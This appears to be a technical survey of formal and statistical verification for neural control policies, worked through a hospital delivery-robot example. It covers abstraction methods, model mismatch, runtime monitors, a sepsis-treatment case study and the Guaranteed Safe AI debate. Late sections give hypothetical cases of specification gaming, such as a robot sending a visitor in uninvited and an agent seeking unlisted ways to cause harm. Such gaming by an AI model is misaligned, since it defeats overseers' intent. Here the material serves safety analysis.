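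According to Gross and Spieker, a 2021 method by Bacci and colleagues was the first to verify that a neural policy keeps a system within a safe region indefinitely. Control engineers often describe a closed region with a barrier function, whose value shows whether a state is inside. If that function is a neural network, as it often is when learned from data, engineers have to verify it too.

The survey by Marzari and colleagues classifies methods by whether they are formal or probabilistic, whether they cover one step or many, and how strong a guarantee they give. It also rates how easily each can be applied to a trained policy. Only three of the methods it compares cover many steps, and there are no standard benchmarks for this kind of verification. The survey attributes this to the difficulty of modeling dynamics, uncertainty and requirements over time. As a result, published results come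 from different tasks, and a hospital choosing a tool can't easily compare them. The survey's coverage of this area is also incomplete, since it cites neither Bacci and Parker nor Delgrange and colleagues, whose methods address whole runs.

### Abstracting the network and the environment together

Bacci and Parker (2020), in *Probabilistic Guarantees for Safe Deep Reinforcement Learning*, verify a neural policy over a fixed number of steps by building an over-approximation of the policy and its environment together. Their method, MOSAIC, handles networks that choose one action per state and machines that sometimes fail to carry it out correctly. Each abstract state is a box, which gives a range for every variable, such as angle and speed. The method

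1. starts with boxes that cover all the possible initial states;
2. splits each box until the network chooses the same action everywhere in each piece;
3. computes, for each piece and each possible fault, a box that contains every state the system could reach next;
4. treats a box as a failure if any part of it overlaps the unsafe region;
5. repeats steps 2 to 4 up to the time limit, then uses PRISM to compute the maximum probability of failure.

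For the second step, MOSAIC adds a layer to the network. The layer's output is negative if the network chooses a given action and positive if it doesn't. If the whole range of outputs for a box is negative, the network always chooses that action there. If the range includes zero, MOSAIC cuts the box in half and checks each half.

Bacci and Parker prove that the probability PRISM computes is an upper bound on the real probability. They tested the method on a pendulum and on a pole balanced on a cart, with a one-in-five chance that the machine would carry out an action twice. The method could analyze only seven steps ahead. The pendulum has two variables, but its abstraction had about 160,000 states and took roughly 50 minutes to build and solve.

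*Verified Probabilistic Policies for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Bacci and Parker, 2022) covers policies that assign a probability to each action. These probabilities may change slightly from one state to the next, so splitting the state space into boxes until the network picks a single action in each one doesn't work. The paper instead gives each action a range of probabilities in each box, which produces an interval model. An optimization program finds the lowest and highest scores the network can give each action in the box, and the method converts these scores into the limits of that range.

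For the hospital robot, suppose "start" is a region of floor in which the network's score for "long" is between 4.4 and 4.8, and its score for "short" is between 0 and 0.2. The probability of "short" is highest when its own score is highest and the score for "long" is lowest:

$$\frac{e^{0.2}}{e^{0.2} + e^{4.4}} \approx 0.015.$$

The opposite combination gives about 0.008. If the rest of the model is exact, the violation probability is at most 0.015/46, or about 0.0003, from anywhere in the region. When the range of probabilities for an action is too wide, the method samples the network at 1,000 points in the region, uses the samples to choose where to split the region, and analyzes each part separately.

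The shape of the regions matters a lot. In one test, an agent had to keep a ball bouncing for 20 steps by hitting it with a paddle. The table gives the results for the larger of two sets of starting positions and speeds. With merging, the program reuses an earlier region when a new one lies entirely inside it.

| Regions | Merging | Upper bound on failure | Minutes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rectangles | yes | 0.63 | 30 |
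| Rectangles | no | 0.006 | 91 |
| Octagons | yes | 0.0 | 33 |
| Octagons | no | 0.0 | 111 |

The octagons show that the policy never fails within 20 steps, so the 0.63 was a false alarm. A rectangle that contains both a high, slow ball and a low, fast one must also contain a low, slow ball, which may be about to stop. An octagon can exclude the low, slow ball because its sides can be diagonal.

The other tests were less conclusive. In a cruise-control task over seven steps, the upper bound on the probability of a collision ranged from 0.031 to 0.62, depending on the abstraction's settings. For an inverted pendulum, the bound was 0.057 over six steps. The method doesn't provide a guaranteed lower bound, so we can't tell from these figures how much of the estimated risk comes from the policy and how much from the abstraction. An engineer could find out more by sampling runs or searching for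 a failure.

These methods require a known model of the environment. The networks in the 2022 tests had only two hidden layers of 32 or 64 neurons, and Gross and Spieker note that such methods scale poorly to larger networks.

### Learning the abstraction from runs

If no model of the environment is available, a program can learn an abstraction from recorded runs and estimate how much it differs from the real environment. Delgrange and colleagues train a neural network to assign each real state to one of finitely many abstract states. Training also produces transition probabilities for the abstract states and a simpler, "distilled" version of the policy that acts on them. Standard model checkers such as PRISM and Storm can then analyze the resulting model.

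The method measures the model's error while the distilled policy runs in the real environment. The transition error $L_P$ is the average total variation between the real distribution over next abstract states and the learned one. The reward error $L_R$ is the average difference in reward. Delgrange, Nowé and Pérez (2023), in *Wasserstein Auto-encoded MDPs*, write the resulting guarantee as

$$\mathbb{E}_{s \sim \xi}\big[\tilde d(s, \phi(s))\big] \le \frac{L_R + \gamma L_P}{1-\gamma}.$$

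Here $\phi(s)$ is the abstract state assigned to $s$, and $\xi$ describes how often the policy visits each state in the long run. The distance $\tilde d$ is a graded version of bisimulation. It is zero if two states are bisimilar, and otherwise it bounds how much their discounted probabilities of reaching a labeled state can differ. The factor $\gamma/(1-\gamma)$ plays a role similar to that of $H$ in the earlier bound, and equals 99 when $\gamma$ is 0.99.

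The guarantee assumes that the system settles into a stable long-run pattern of visits to states, as it does when a task restarts after each run, and that no abstract state contains both forbidden and permitted states. The program can estimate both errors from sampled runs at a stated confidence, without access to the environment's probabilities.

The 2023 version minimizes these errors directly during training. The earlier version minimized substitutes for them and tended to assign every real state to the same abstract state unless the researchers took extra steps. The new version distilled policies up to ten times faster, and some of them performed better than the originals. But the guarantee covers only the distilled policy, so the hospital would have to install that policy in its robots or verify the original network separately.

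Later work applies the method to larger tasks. *Composing Reinforcement Learning Policies, with Formal Guarantees* (2024) trains a distilled policy for each room of a building, then computes a planner that uses a map to choose among them. According to the paper, reasoning about a distilled model gives a guarantee only if the distillation comes with an error bound. *Deep SPI* (2025) uses learned world models to improve policies safely, and *Foundation World Models for Agents that Learn, Verify, and Adapt Reliably* (2026) sets out a research agenda for agents that learn and verify such models as they go.

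For a rare violation, the main weakness is that the error is averaged over the states the policy visits. If the hospital robot starts a new delivery after each run, it spends only about 0.4% of its steps at the door. Suppose a learned model leaves out the drift into the ward but is otherwise perfect. Its transition error is 0.02 at the door and zero elsewhere, so $L_P$ is only about 0.00007, even though the violation probability in the model is zero. The bound still holds, because with $\gamma = 0.99$ and no reward error it allows an average difference of 0.007, about 32 times the robot's true violation probability. The hospital could find the mistake by starting extra test runs at the door and measuring the model's error there separately.

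## From the verified model to the policy in use

A checker analyzes a policy connected to a model of its environment, but the hospital runs the policy on a robot, in a building with cameras, software updates and staff. As Marzari and colleagues point out, most verification methods work on an abstraction of the loop between policy and environment, so we can't interpret a guarantee without knowing what the abstraction leaves out.

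Under greedy execution, the hospital robot's violation probability is exactly 0. Each row of the table changes one detail.

| What differs in the hospital | Violation probability |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 0 |
| Robots at the door drift into the ward with probability 0.05, not 0.02 | 0 |
| Robots can slip from the bypass into the ward through a side door, with probability 0.0005 per step | 1 in 1,900 |
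| A camera fault makes the network choose "short" in one delivery in 500 | 1 in 23,000 |
| After three failed moves at the bypass, the software sends the robot past the ward door | 1 in 368,000 |
| An update switches the robot to sampled execution | 1 in 4,600 |
| Builders close the bypass on one day in 20 | 1 in 920 |

### Why a verified zero is fragile

With the side door, a robot at the bypass reaches the pharmacy with probability 0.9495, stays where it is with probability 0.05 and enters the ward with probability 0.0005. The chance of eventually entering the ward satisfies $x = 0.0005 + 0.05\,x$, so $x = 0.0005/0.95 = 1/1{,}900$. At 200 deliveries a day, robots that were proved never to enter the ward would enter it about once every nine or ten days.

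The violation probability was zero only because there was no path to the ward, so adding any path, however improbable, makes it greater than zero. The policy can still meet a limit above zero. With the side door, the violation probability is about 0.0005 under greedy execution and 0.0007 under sampled execution, both within the limit of 0.001.

Wrong probabilities for known transitions do not change a computed probability of zero, so an engineer who wants to rely on such a result should look mainly for transitions that the model omits.

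### Missing transitions and wrong probabilities

Models estimated from data often omit transitions that can occur. *ICU-Sepsis* (Choudhary, Gupta and Thomas, 2024) presents an environment model for treating sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, built from the records of about 17,000 intensive-care patients. Each transition probability is estimated from how often the transition occurred in the records, so any transition that never occurred there has probability zero. Some of these estimates are based on only about 20 uses of a treatment. An outcome that didn't occur in 20 observations could still have a true probability as high as 14%, at 95% confidence.

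If doctors used a treatment less often in a given state, the model assigns it the average outcome of the more common treatments in that state. If a policy prescribed a dose that doctors avoided because it was dangerous, the model would predict the same outcome as for an ordinary dose. This helps explain why a policy that picks treatments at random has a survival probability of 0.78 in the model, the same as the doctors' estimated policy.

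Probabilities can also be wrong when no transition is missing. *Anytime-Valid Monitoring of Robust Stochastic Models* (Kurečka, Andriushchenko and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent that moves left or right along a line of cells. In the model, a move succeeds with a probability between 0.65 and 0.85, and otherwise takes the agent the opposite way. In the real environment, wind pushes the agent to the right, so moves to the right succeed with probability 0.95 and moves to the left with probability 0.55, both outside the model's range. If a forbidden cell lies just to the agent's right and it tries to move left, the chance of a violation on that move is at most 0.35 in the model but 0.45 in the real environment.

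### Wrong readings and hidden memory

The usual check gives the network the true state, but in use the network gets whatever the sensors report. In the bridge maintenance study, Gross assumes that inspectors' ratings are correct, although he cites research in which inspectors rated the same component several points apart on the ten-point scale. He also tested a version of the policy that received only a high, medium or low rating for the first bridge. The failure probability hardly changed (0.0354 against 0.0355), so the policy doesn't need precise ratings for that bridge. But this test always put the bridge in the right group, so it doesn't show what happens if an inspector rates a bridge in serious condition as fair.

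An engineer who knows the error rates can include them in the induced Markov chain. If $O(o \mid s)$ is the probability that the sensors report $o$ when the true state is $s$, the chain's transition probabilities are

$$P_\pi(s,s') = \sum_o O(o \mid s) \sum_a \pi(a \mid o)\, P(s,a,s').$$

For the camera fault in the table, this gives a violation probability of 1/500 × 1/46, or 1 in 23,000. The formula assumes that errors in successive readings are independent. A dirty lens can cause the same error many times in a row, so the state would also have to record whether the lens is dirty.

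The software around the policy may have a memory too. In the rerouting example, the network is memoryless, but the navigation software counts failed moves. The probability of three failures in a row at the bypass is 0.05³, or 0.000125, and the robot then faces the usual risk of 1/46 at the door. The engineer can add the count to the state, as with the consent flag, but she may not know that the count exists, especially if a different company wrote the software.

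### Changes to the policy or the world

A policy can change even without retraining. Engineers often compress a network by rounding its weights or deleting some of them so that it can run on a robot's small computer. In a state where two actions have almost equal scores, rounding can change which one the network ranks first. Switching from greedy to sampled execution leaves the weights the same, but in Crazy Climber it took the policy from never colliding to being certain to collide eventually.

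For greedy execution, the engineer can test whether the old result still applies by running both networks on every state in the old induced chain. If they choose the same action in each state, the two chains are identical and so are all the verified probabilities. This test isn't enough for sampled execution, since small changes in the action probabilities change the chain.

The world can also change while the policy stays the same, as when builders close the bypass. Sometimes the policy itself causes the change. Nurses who notice that the robots always take the bypass might start opening the side door to collect medicines from them. This would give the robots a way into the ward that the engineer couldn't have found by surveying the building before they arrived, because the nurses would be opening the door only in response to the policy.

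### What a check of a sepsis policy proved

*Formally Verifying and Explaining Sepsis Treatment Policies with COOL-MC* (Gross, 2026) shows that an exact result about a model can differ greatly from a claim about patients. The study used the model by Choudhary and colleagues. Of the model's 716 states, 713 are clusters of similar patient conditions and three mark the end of treatment. Each cluster has 47 features, such as age, blood pressure and recent doses. Every four hours, the policy chooses one of five levels of intravenous fluid and one of five levels of vasopressors, which are drugs that raise blood pressure. The data come from 2001 to 2012, and survival means being alive after 90 days.

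Gross first computed the best and worst survival probabilities that any policy can achieve in the model, which are 0.8751 and 0.633. Even under the policy that best avoids low blood pressure (the lowest quarter of states), 53% of patients enter such a state at some point, so no policy could satisfy a requirement that patients rarely do so. The model replaces rarely used treatments with an average of common ones, so 0.633 is only the worst that a policy can do with treatments that doctors commonly gave.

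He then trained a neural network in two stages. First, the network learned to imitate the optimal policy that the model checker had computed. He then trained it with reinforcement learning, using a shield that replaced every suboptimal action with an optimal one. The finished policy has a survival probability of 0.8751, the best possible. This is unsurprising given the imitation training and the shield. The result confirms that the network learned the optimal policy but gives little evidence about how well reinforcement learning would do without them.

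Gross also examined which features the network relied on. In 93.4% of states, the most important was the amount of fluid given in the previous four hours. Removing that feature also reduced survival more than removing any other. He suggests the network may have learned to continue or adjust the last dose instead of responding to the patient's condition. This is a reasonable worry, but the other features could still matter even though this one ranked first.

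A simpler explanation may be that the network memorized an action for each input, using the last dose mainly to tell clusters apart. The check gives the network a cluster's average values, so every patient in a cluster looks the same and there are only 713 possible inputs. Under either explanation, the check doesn't cover a real patient whose values lie between two averages.

The study therefore proves that this network achieves the highest possible survival probability in this model, but not that 87.5% of patients would survive or that the network would outperform doctors. The doctors' estimated policy scores 0.78 in the model, and some of the gap between 0.78 and 0.875 may come from chance. Suppose five treatments each save 80% of patients, and each rate is estimated from 20 patients. The highest of the five estimates will be about 90% on average, so an optimizer that picks it will appear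 to gain ten percentage points. Choudhary and colleagues reduced this problem by excluding treatments with fewer than about 20 uses, whereas earlier work set the cutoff at 5. Doctors may also have chosen treatments for reasons that the 47 features don't record, so a drug given mainly to the sickest patients could look harmful.

Choudhary and colleagues say that the model should not guide medical practice, and Gross repeats the warning. One of their reasons is that a policy based only on the current state may change the vasopressor dose abruptly, which can cause high blood pressure or an irregular heartbeat. Another is that treatment standards may have changed since the data were collected. An engineer could write a formula that forbids large jumps in dose, but the survival query doesn't include this requirement.

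### What subgroup queries would show about fairness

Gross proposes using PCTL to check whether some groups of patients have disproportionately low survival. The checker would label clusters by a feature, such as high average age, and compute the survival probability for patients who start in those clusters.

The trained policy's average survival of 0.8751, taken over the clusters in which patients arrive, matches the best possible average. The policy can do this only by also matching the best possible result from every one of these clusters. Apart from rounding, it therefore gives each subgroup the highest survival the model allows. If older patients still survive less often, the cause within the model is their illness or the available treatments, and a different policy wouldn't help them.

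The queries would be more useful for a policy that isn't optimal. If one group's survival rate is 0.10 below its best possible value and another's is only 0.01 below, the policy serves the first group worse. Comparing each group with its own best value is fairer than comparing raw survival rates, since one group may arrive much sicker.

The queries can't detect unfairness within a cluster. Suppose a cluster contains equal numbers of patients from two groups, with true survival rates of 0.70 and 0.90. The model has one set of probabilities for the whole cluster, so it gives both groups a survival rate of 0.80. The queries also can't compare groups that the features don't record.

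Past discrimination could also lower the standard of comparison. If doctors rarely offered a treatment to one group, the treatment may fall below the cutoff of 20 uses in the clusters where that group is common. The model then has no separate estimate of the treatment's effect, and the group's "best possible" survival may be too low. A policy could reach the "best possible" value for every group and still repeat the doctors' unfairness.

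### From simulator to hardware

Curcio, Cao and Caccamo (2026), in *Safe and Robust Neural Policy Learning with Statistical Verification for Sim-to-Real Deployment*, combine training and statistical verification to prepare policies for real machines. In this paper, from August 2026, the policies balance a pole on a cart and fly a small four-rotor drone. The method works as follows:

1. It starts with a small region of initial states that classical control theory certifies as safe for a simplified model.
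2. It trains a policy on scenarios from the region, each consisting of an initial state and a sequence of disturbances.
3. It tests the policy on new random scenarios. If any of them breaks a safety constraint or falls short of a performance target, it adds them to the training set, trains further, and restarts verification from scratch.
4. If the policy passes, it enlarges the region and repeats the process.

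If a policy passes, we can be 99% confident that at most 1% of scenarios lead to a violation or poor performance. By the formula for clean runs, 459 scenarios without a failure would be enough to show this. The paper's reported violation probability of "0%" means only that verification found no failure. Standard reinforcement learning policies violated the constraints in 2.6% to 54% of scenarios. The final regions were about 6 times as large as the initial ones for the cart and 224 times as large for the drone.

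Curcio and colleagues sampled all their scenarios in the simulator, so the 1% statistical bound does not extend to the physical cart or drone. They also tested the final policies on both machines, with and without a powerful fan blowing at them. These tests were successful but limited. The cart, for example, started from only three distances. The results also have no confidence bound.

The simulator's guarantee isn't enough, because it doesn't predict how well a policy will perform on the real cart. An ordinary policy and one trained with added noise in its observations and actions both passed verification as safe in the simulator, with no failures. On the real cart, starting 10 centimeters from the target, the noise-trained policy settled in 58 steps and the ordinary one took 770.

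Curcio and colleagues also tested drone policies from the first stage of training in a second, more detailed simulator. Both policies had passed verification for the small initial region, but neither completed its flight. The final policies did, and the paper concludes that a large verified region is essential for moving a policy to hardware. The evidence for this is weak, since the final policies had also trained for longer and on harder scenarios. Curcio and colleagues leave a closer link between the statistical guarantee and the real world to future work.

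### Testing the real system

A test in the actual building also covers mismatches that nobody thought to model, but it can miss rare violations. With the side door in place, there would still be a 59% chance of seeing no violations in 1,000 deliveries. The result applies only to the building as it was during the test, so it doesn't account for nurses starting to open the side door a month later.

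### Monitoring the model's assumptions

A monitor can keep checking after the robots enter service. Manganaris and colleagues note that run-time monitoring scales better than verification before deployment but gives weaker guarantees, and that it can halt a policy so that a person can step in. Some monitors look for violations of the requirement itself. Others compare what happens with what the environment model predicts, and warn the hospital when a verified result may no longer apply.

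Kurečka and colleagues build a monitor of the second kind from bets against the model. In the model, the robot fails to move at the bypass with probability 0.05. The monitor starts with 1 unit of money, which doubles whenever the robot fails to move and is multiplied by 18/19 whenever it moves. If the model is right, the average multiplier is 0.05 × 2 + 0.95 × 18/19 = 1, so the money doesn't grow on average.

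The monitor raises an alarm when its money reaches 100 units. If the model is right, the chance of this ever happening is at most 1/100, however long the robots work, as with the sequential test for sampled runs. If the robot actually fails to move with probability 0.10, the money grows by about 2% per step and typically reaches 100 after about 220 steps, or one day of deliveries. If the model gives a range for a probability, the bet must be fair under every value in the range.

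If the robot's attempts to move failed less often than predicted, the model would also be wrong, but this bet would lose money, so a monitor needs several bets. Kurečka and colleagues average the winnings of many betting rules. In tests on 23 environments, their monitor usually detected errors faster than earlier monitors.

*Alignment Monitoring* (Henzinger, Kueffner and colleagues, 2025) instead scores each prediction against the next state and computes a confidence interval for the average score. This takes about 260 microseconds per step, even with a million possible next states. But errors can cancel out in the average. In the windy example, an agent that moves left and right equally often succeeds with probability (0.95 + 0.55)/2 = 0.75, exactly as the model predicts, so the average score looks normal. A monitor that takes the direction of each move into account would detect the wind.

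The most serious limit of monitoring for a "never" requirement is that the model may lack a transition that can occur. A monitor can raise an alarm the first time such a transition occurs, but for the side door, that first occurrence is a robot entering the ward. The alarm may prevent the next intrusion, but it comes too late to protect the patient inside. Henzinger and colleagues suggest giving extra weight to transitions out of a set of states that is inescapable in the model, which would suit this case. To get a warning before a violation, the hospital needs a model detailed enough to exclude the robot's drift toward the side door as well as its entry.

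A monitor also covers only what has happened so far. Under greedy execution the robots never visit the door, so months of normal records provide no evidence about the probabilities there. And the monitor depends on the sensors, so if the camera reports "bypass" while the robot is in the ward, the monitor receives no signal that would trigger an alarm.

### Checking again after every change

Gross recommends verifying a policy again after every modification, which takes little computation for models as small as his. The hospital could require a new check for every software update, covering the network together with its rounding, its execution mode and any rules for rerouting.

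This works only for changes the hospital knows about. A vendor may update the robots remotely, and nobody announces that nurses have begun opening a door. Rechecking the policy against an old model also repeats that model's mistakes. After an alarm, the engineer has to find the cause and correct the model before running the checker again. Once she adds the side door, the graph search finds the path from the bypass to the ward, and the policy fails the "never" requirement until someone locks the door.

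## What “never enters a forbidden state” assures

Under greedy execution, a graph search proves that the hospital robot never enters the ward in the model. The hospital would like to conclude that its robots never enter a private room uninvited, and this requires five premises:

1. The forbidden states capture the norm, so a robot can't break the norm without entering one.
2. The labels mark the right states.
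3. The model contains every starting point and every transition that can occur in the world.
4. The policy that the engineer checked is the policy that runs.
5. The checker is correct.

Therefore the deployed robot never does what the norm forbids.

If all five premises are true, the conclusion follows. A successful check doesn't establish any of them, so each needs evidence of its own.

### Evidence for the premises

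Only people can judge whether the forbidden states capture the norm. The hospital can describe a few dozen situations to patients and nurses, ask whether the robot would be in the wrong in each, and compare their answers with the formula's results. If the forbidden states don't capture the norm, the engineer still knows that the robot stays out of them, but this no longer supports the ethical claim.

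To check the labels, staff can walk through the building with a list of the labeled states. In a large model, where a program assigns labels from a floor plan, they can inspect a random sample instead. If they find no mistakes among 300 unlabeled states, they can be 95% confident that at most 1% of the unlabeled states should have had the label. This is weak support for a "never" claim, because a violation can go undetected if even one label is missing. The engineer should label doubtful states as forbidden, because extra labels don't cause this problem. If the program also labels part of the corridor, a robot that never enters a labeled state still never enters the ward.

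Evidence that no transitions are missing comes from surveys of the building, incident records, tests and monitoring. Some omissions don't matter, such as a hidden way into the ward from the short route under greedy execution, because the robot never takes that route. A hidden way in from the bypass makes the "never" claim false, but the robot may still meet a limit above zero, as in the side-door example.

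To confirm that the right policy is running, the engineer can compare a cryptographic fingerprint of the robot's weights with that of the file she checked. She has to compare the execution mode, the rule for unavailable actions and the camera software separately. A result that holds for every policy still applies if the policy changes. For example, if the hospital locks the ward door and the checker then finds that no policy can reach the ward, that remains true after the robot is retrained or switched to sampled execution.

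The engineer can test the checker on small models with known answers, or run the same query in both PRISM and Storm. For a "never" claim, she can also ask for a certificate, such as the closed region containing only "start", "bypass" and "pharmacy". Anyone with the transition table can check the certificate without trusting the program that found it.

### How doubts add up

Suppose the hospital's staff judge that there is a 5% chance that the forbidden states miss part of the norm, a 2% chance of a wrong label, a 5% chance of a missing transition, a 1% chance that a different policy is running and a 0.1% chance that the checker is wrong. The probability that at least one premise is false can't exceed the sum of these doubts:

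$$0.05 + 0.02 + 0.05 + 0.01 + 0.001 = 0.131.$$

The hospital can therefore have at least 86.9% confidence in the conclusion, however the doubts about the premises are related. The probability that all five premises are true is 87.5% if the doubts are independent and 95% if they overlap as much as possible. The conclusion may also be true when a premise is false, for instance if the model omits a door that the robots never use.

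A perfect checker would raise the lower bound only from 86.9% to 87.0%. Halving the doubt about missing transitions would raise it to 89.4%, so an engineer would gain more by looking for those transitions than by improving the checker.

Nobody can calculate the 5% figures, but evidence can change them. Suppose the doubt about missing transitions is entirely about a possible side door that would let robots into the ward on 1 in 1,900 deliveries. By Bayes' rule, 1,000 deliveries without an intrusion reduce that doubt from 5% to 3%. After 10,000 such deliveries, which take 50 days, the doubt is below 0.03% and the lower bound on confidence is almost 92%.

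The 13.1% measures doubt about the argument, not the share of deliveries that end in the ward. The possible side door adds only 0.05/1,900, or 1 in 38,000, to the risk of a single delivery. But the door either exists or doesn't, so the risks of different deliveries are closely linked. Over a year of 73,000 deliveries, the possible side door causes about two intrusions on average, but this average combines a 95% chance of none with a 5% chance of about 38.

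### When a property holds for the wrong reason

A property is vacuously satisfied if it holds for an irrelevant reason. The simplest example is an agent with no outputs. Jilk (2016) notes in *Limits to Verification and Validation of Agentic Behavior* that it is easy to prove that such an agent conforms to a set of rules. This assumes the rules never require it to act. The language model that stayed on the top row of Frozen Lake satisfied its safety property in much the same way.

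A label that marks no state has the same effect. In the hospital's PRISM file, the ward is state 3. If the engineer types `label "ward" = s=5`, no state has the label, and the probability of reaching a state labelled "ward" is 0 under every policy.

Two extra queries help detect these problems. The first, `P=? [ F "pharmacy" ]`, gives the probability that the robot reaches its goal. The second, `Pmax=? [ F "ward" ]`, runs on the environment model without the policy and shows whether any policy could violate the property. The table assumes greedy execution, and its second row also assumes a model with an added "wait" action.

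| Situation | Enters ward | Reaches pharmacy | Highest chance of entering, any policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained policy | 0 | 1 | 1/46 |
| Robot never leaves "start" | 0 | 0 | 1/46 |
| Label marks no state | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Hospital has locked the ward door | 0 | 1 | 0 |

The last two rows have identical numbers, although the third describes a mistake and the fourth the best protection in the table. A maximum of 0 therefore needs an explanation, which the engineer can find by listing the labeled states. If the list includes the ward, the building rather than the network prevents the violation.

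The goal query has to match what the robot is for. A robot that reliably supplies the pharmacy might never deliver to private rooms, even when patients ask it to. It would satisfy "never enter uninvited" without having to distinguish an invitation from a refusal. In the model with a consent flag, the engineer should also check that the robot enters when the patient has agreed.

Jilk describes a subtler form of vacuity. Suppose one component of an agent can output either "choose a good action" or "choose a bad action". The developers can easily prove that it always outputs the first, but the rest of the software determines what the agent does, so the proof covers only the agent's intentions. The hospital would make this mistake if it labeled a state as forbidden only when the robot's planner has the ward as its destination. A robot that drifted into the ward from the door while heading for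 the pharmacy would then not be in a forbidden state.

### Three cases in which the formula holds

Even a property that passes these tests may fail to capture the norm. In each of the following cases, the robot never enters the ward.

In the first case, the robot blocks the ward door by stopping in front of it, so the patient can't leave and a nurse can't enter. The robot hasn't broken the privacy rule, but it would be wrong to conclude from the verified property that it respects patients' rooms. A second property can cover blocking. If the hospital defines blocking as three failed moves in a row at the door, the sampled policy blocks the door in about 1 of every 195,000 deliveries. An engineer can compute this from the existing probabilities after adding a counter to the state.

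In the second case, the robot asks a passing visitor to take a parcel to the patient's bedside. The visitor goes in uninvited while the robot stays in the corridor. If the reward depends on where the parcel ends up, training may favor this behavior. Jilk discusses the same difficulty with the rule "never kill a human". A list of forbidden methods will always be incomplete, so an agent that gains from a killing can look for a method that isn't listed. A broader rule against causing a death would cover every method, but someone would then have to define "cause".

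If the hospital labeled as forbidden every state in which an uninvited person is in the ward, the robot would be blamed for visitors who would have gone in anyway. A better test compares the probability of an uninvited entry under the robot's policy with the probability under a policy that never speaks to visitors. If the figures are 5% and 2% per day, the robot's requests account for three percentage points. The comparison requires a model of how visitors respond to a robot, which is much harder to build than a map of the corridors.

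In the third case, a patient falls and calls for help while the robot waits outside. Here the rule forbids too much. The hospital could treat a call for help as an invitation, or require the robot to fetch someone:

`P>=1 [ G ("call" => P>=0.99 [ F<=2 "alerted" ]) ]`

Under this formula, whenever a patient calls, the robot must alert a nurse within two steps with probability at least 0.99. The robot can do this without entering. If no nurse is on duty, the hospital has to decide whether helping the patient outweighs the rule against going in.

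The third case also shows how verification can make a bad rule more harmful. A robot that follows the rule imperfectly might go in and help, but one proven never to enter will always stay outside. The hospital should therefore work through hard cases before the engineer begins verification.

### Proofs about programs and physical machines

In *Program Verification: The Very Idea* (1988), the philosopher James Fetzer argued that a proof can establish how a program behaves on an abstract machine, because definitions fix what that machine does. No proof can settle how a physical computer will behave when it runs the program, because that is an empirical question.

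In the hospital, too, the transition table defines the model, so we can deduce that the model has no path from the bypass to the ward. That deduction may not hold in the actual corridor, where a memory fault could change the robot's action or someone could leave a door open.

Fetzer's distinction is sound, but the proof is still useful. With the proof, the hospital doesn't need evidence about every route a robot might take over years of service. It can concentrate on a few factual questions, such as whether any door connects the bypass to the ward, which staff can check in an afternoon.

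### Why undecidability doesn't rule out the check

Jilk's paper also proves that no general procedure can decide whether an agent complies with a set of rules. Its agent chooses each action on the basis of the whole history of its inputs and actions. The rules are a set $G$ of good histories. Some histories must be bad, and the agent must always have an action available that keeps its history good. An agent $P$ complies if

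$$h\,P(h)\,x \in G \quad \text{for every history } h \in G \text{ and every input } x,$$

where $h\,P(h)\,x$ is the history $h$ followed by the agent's action and the next input.

For any such rules, one can construct an agent that complies and another that doesn't, and whether an agent complies depends on what its program computes. Rice's theorem, from 1953, states that no procedure can correctly decide such a property for every program. For example, a robot could run an arbitrary program in the background and enter the ward if that program ever finishes. A procedure that could always determine whether such a robot complies could also determine whether any program finishes, which Alan Turing proved impossible.

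The theorem doesn't apply to the hospital check because a memoryless policy on a finite model is a finite table. The network performs a fixed number of calculations in each state, so building and searching the chain always finishes.

The theorem rules out a single procedure that can verify every agent, but a developer may still be able to prove that a particular agent complies, even a complex one, as Jilk acknowledges. In its *Response to 'Superintelligence cannot be contained'*, CSER, a Cambridge research center on existential risk, makes the same point against a similar argument. A program that prints "I am not dangerous" and stops is predictable, even though no procedure can predict every program.

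Policies with memory are hard to verify in practice because they can have so many memory states. A recurrent network that stores 100 numbers of 32 bits each has $2^{3200}$ possible memory states, which is finite, so the question is decidable in principle, but no computer could check them all. An engineer can instead use an over-approximation of the memory states the policy can reach. Marzari and colleagues point out that this may include states that no real history could produce, which can cause false alarms.

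Jilk's argument about consequences weakens the hospital's claim more. Rules about an agent's outputs are useful only if we know what those outputs lead to, and for a physical agent this requires a model of the world, including the people in it. Jilk concludes that certainty about good outcomes is unattainable for general artificial intelligence, but allows that limited verification can be useful in a narrow, regulated domain. A hospital corridor reasonably fits that description.

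### The dispute over guaranteed safe AI

*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, a 2024 position paper by Dalrymple and colleagues, proposes using proofs of this general kind for advanced AI systems. The approach has three parts: a world model, which describes how the system's outputs affect its surroundings; a safety specification; and a verifier, which checks the outputs against the specification. The hospital's environment model, PCTL formula and model checker are small examples of these three parts.

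Dickson (2024), in *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety*, argues that such proofs concern symbols and can't provide strong guarantees about the physical world. For example, engineers used a verification tool to show that the software for the Perseverance rover's 2021 Mars landing had no internal bugs of certain kinds, but this guaranteed nothing about the landing. About half of all Mars missions have failed, and one analysis attributes roughly 20% of the risk to software. On those figures, perfect software would still leave a failure rate of about 40%.

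Dickson adds that the most serious threats are too complex to model. Proving that a DNA sequence is harmless would require simulating years of its effects on a human body, but a leading simulation in 2022 covered only 20 minutes in the life of one very simple cell. A comment published with the essay replies that the proposals concern narrower claims, such as that a DNA synthesizer can't produce certain known pathogens.

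The comment is right that a narrow claim needs a much smaller model. The hospital doesn't have to simulate its patients to show that a locked door keeps robots out. But a narrow claim provides less assurance. A synthesizer that can't make any pathogen on a list might still make one that isn't on it, just as a robot that never enters the ward might still send a visitor in.

In the talk *Formal Verification is Overrated*, Hatfield-Dodds objects that formal verification leaves the safety problem unsolved, having "just moved it around a bit", because someone still has to show that the world model matches the world. He would rather work directly on what could go wrong.

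*In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* accepts that the guarantees concern a model, but argues that the model must be accurate but need not be exact. A model that puts a temperature below 50 degrees is accurate if the temperature is 20, and that bound may be all a proof needs. The model can leave uncertain quantities open, as the hospital's interval model did with the slip probabilities. The reply points out that every approach to AI safety relies on assumptions about the world, and that Guaranteed Safe AI makes them explicit.

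This answers the objection that models are imprecise, but not that they may be incomplete. If nobody knows about the side door, the engineer will give the transition from the bypass to the ward a range from 0 to 0, and the proof will be wrong. Doing better is hard, as one of the reply's own examples shows. Google DeepMind trained a table-tennis robot in a simulation that represented the bat's soft rubber with three extra springs. The simulation was good enough for the robot to win matches against people, but by the reply's own account, this simplification has no certified error bound.

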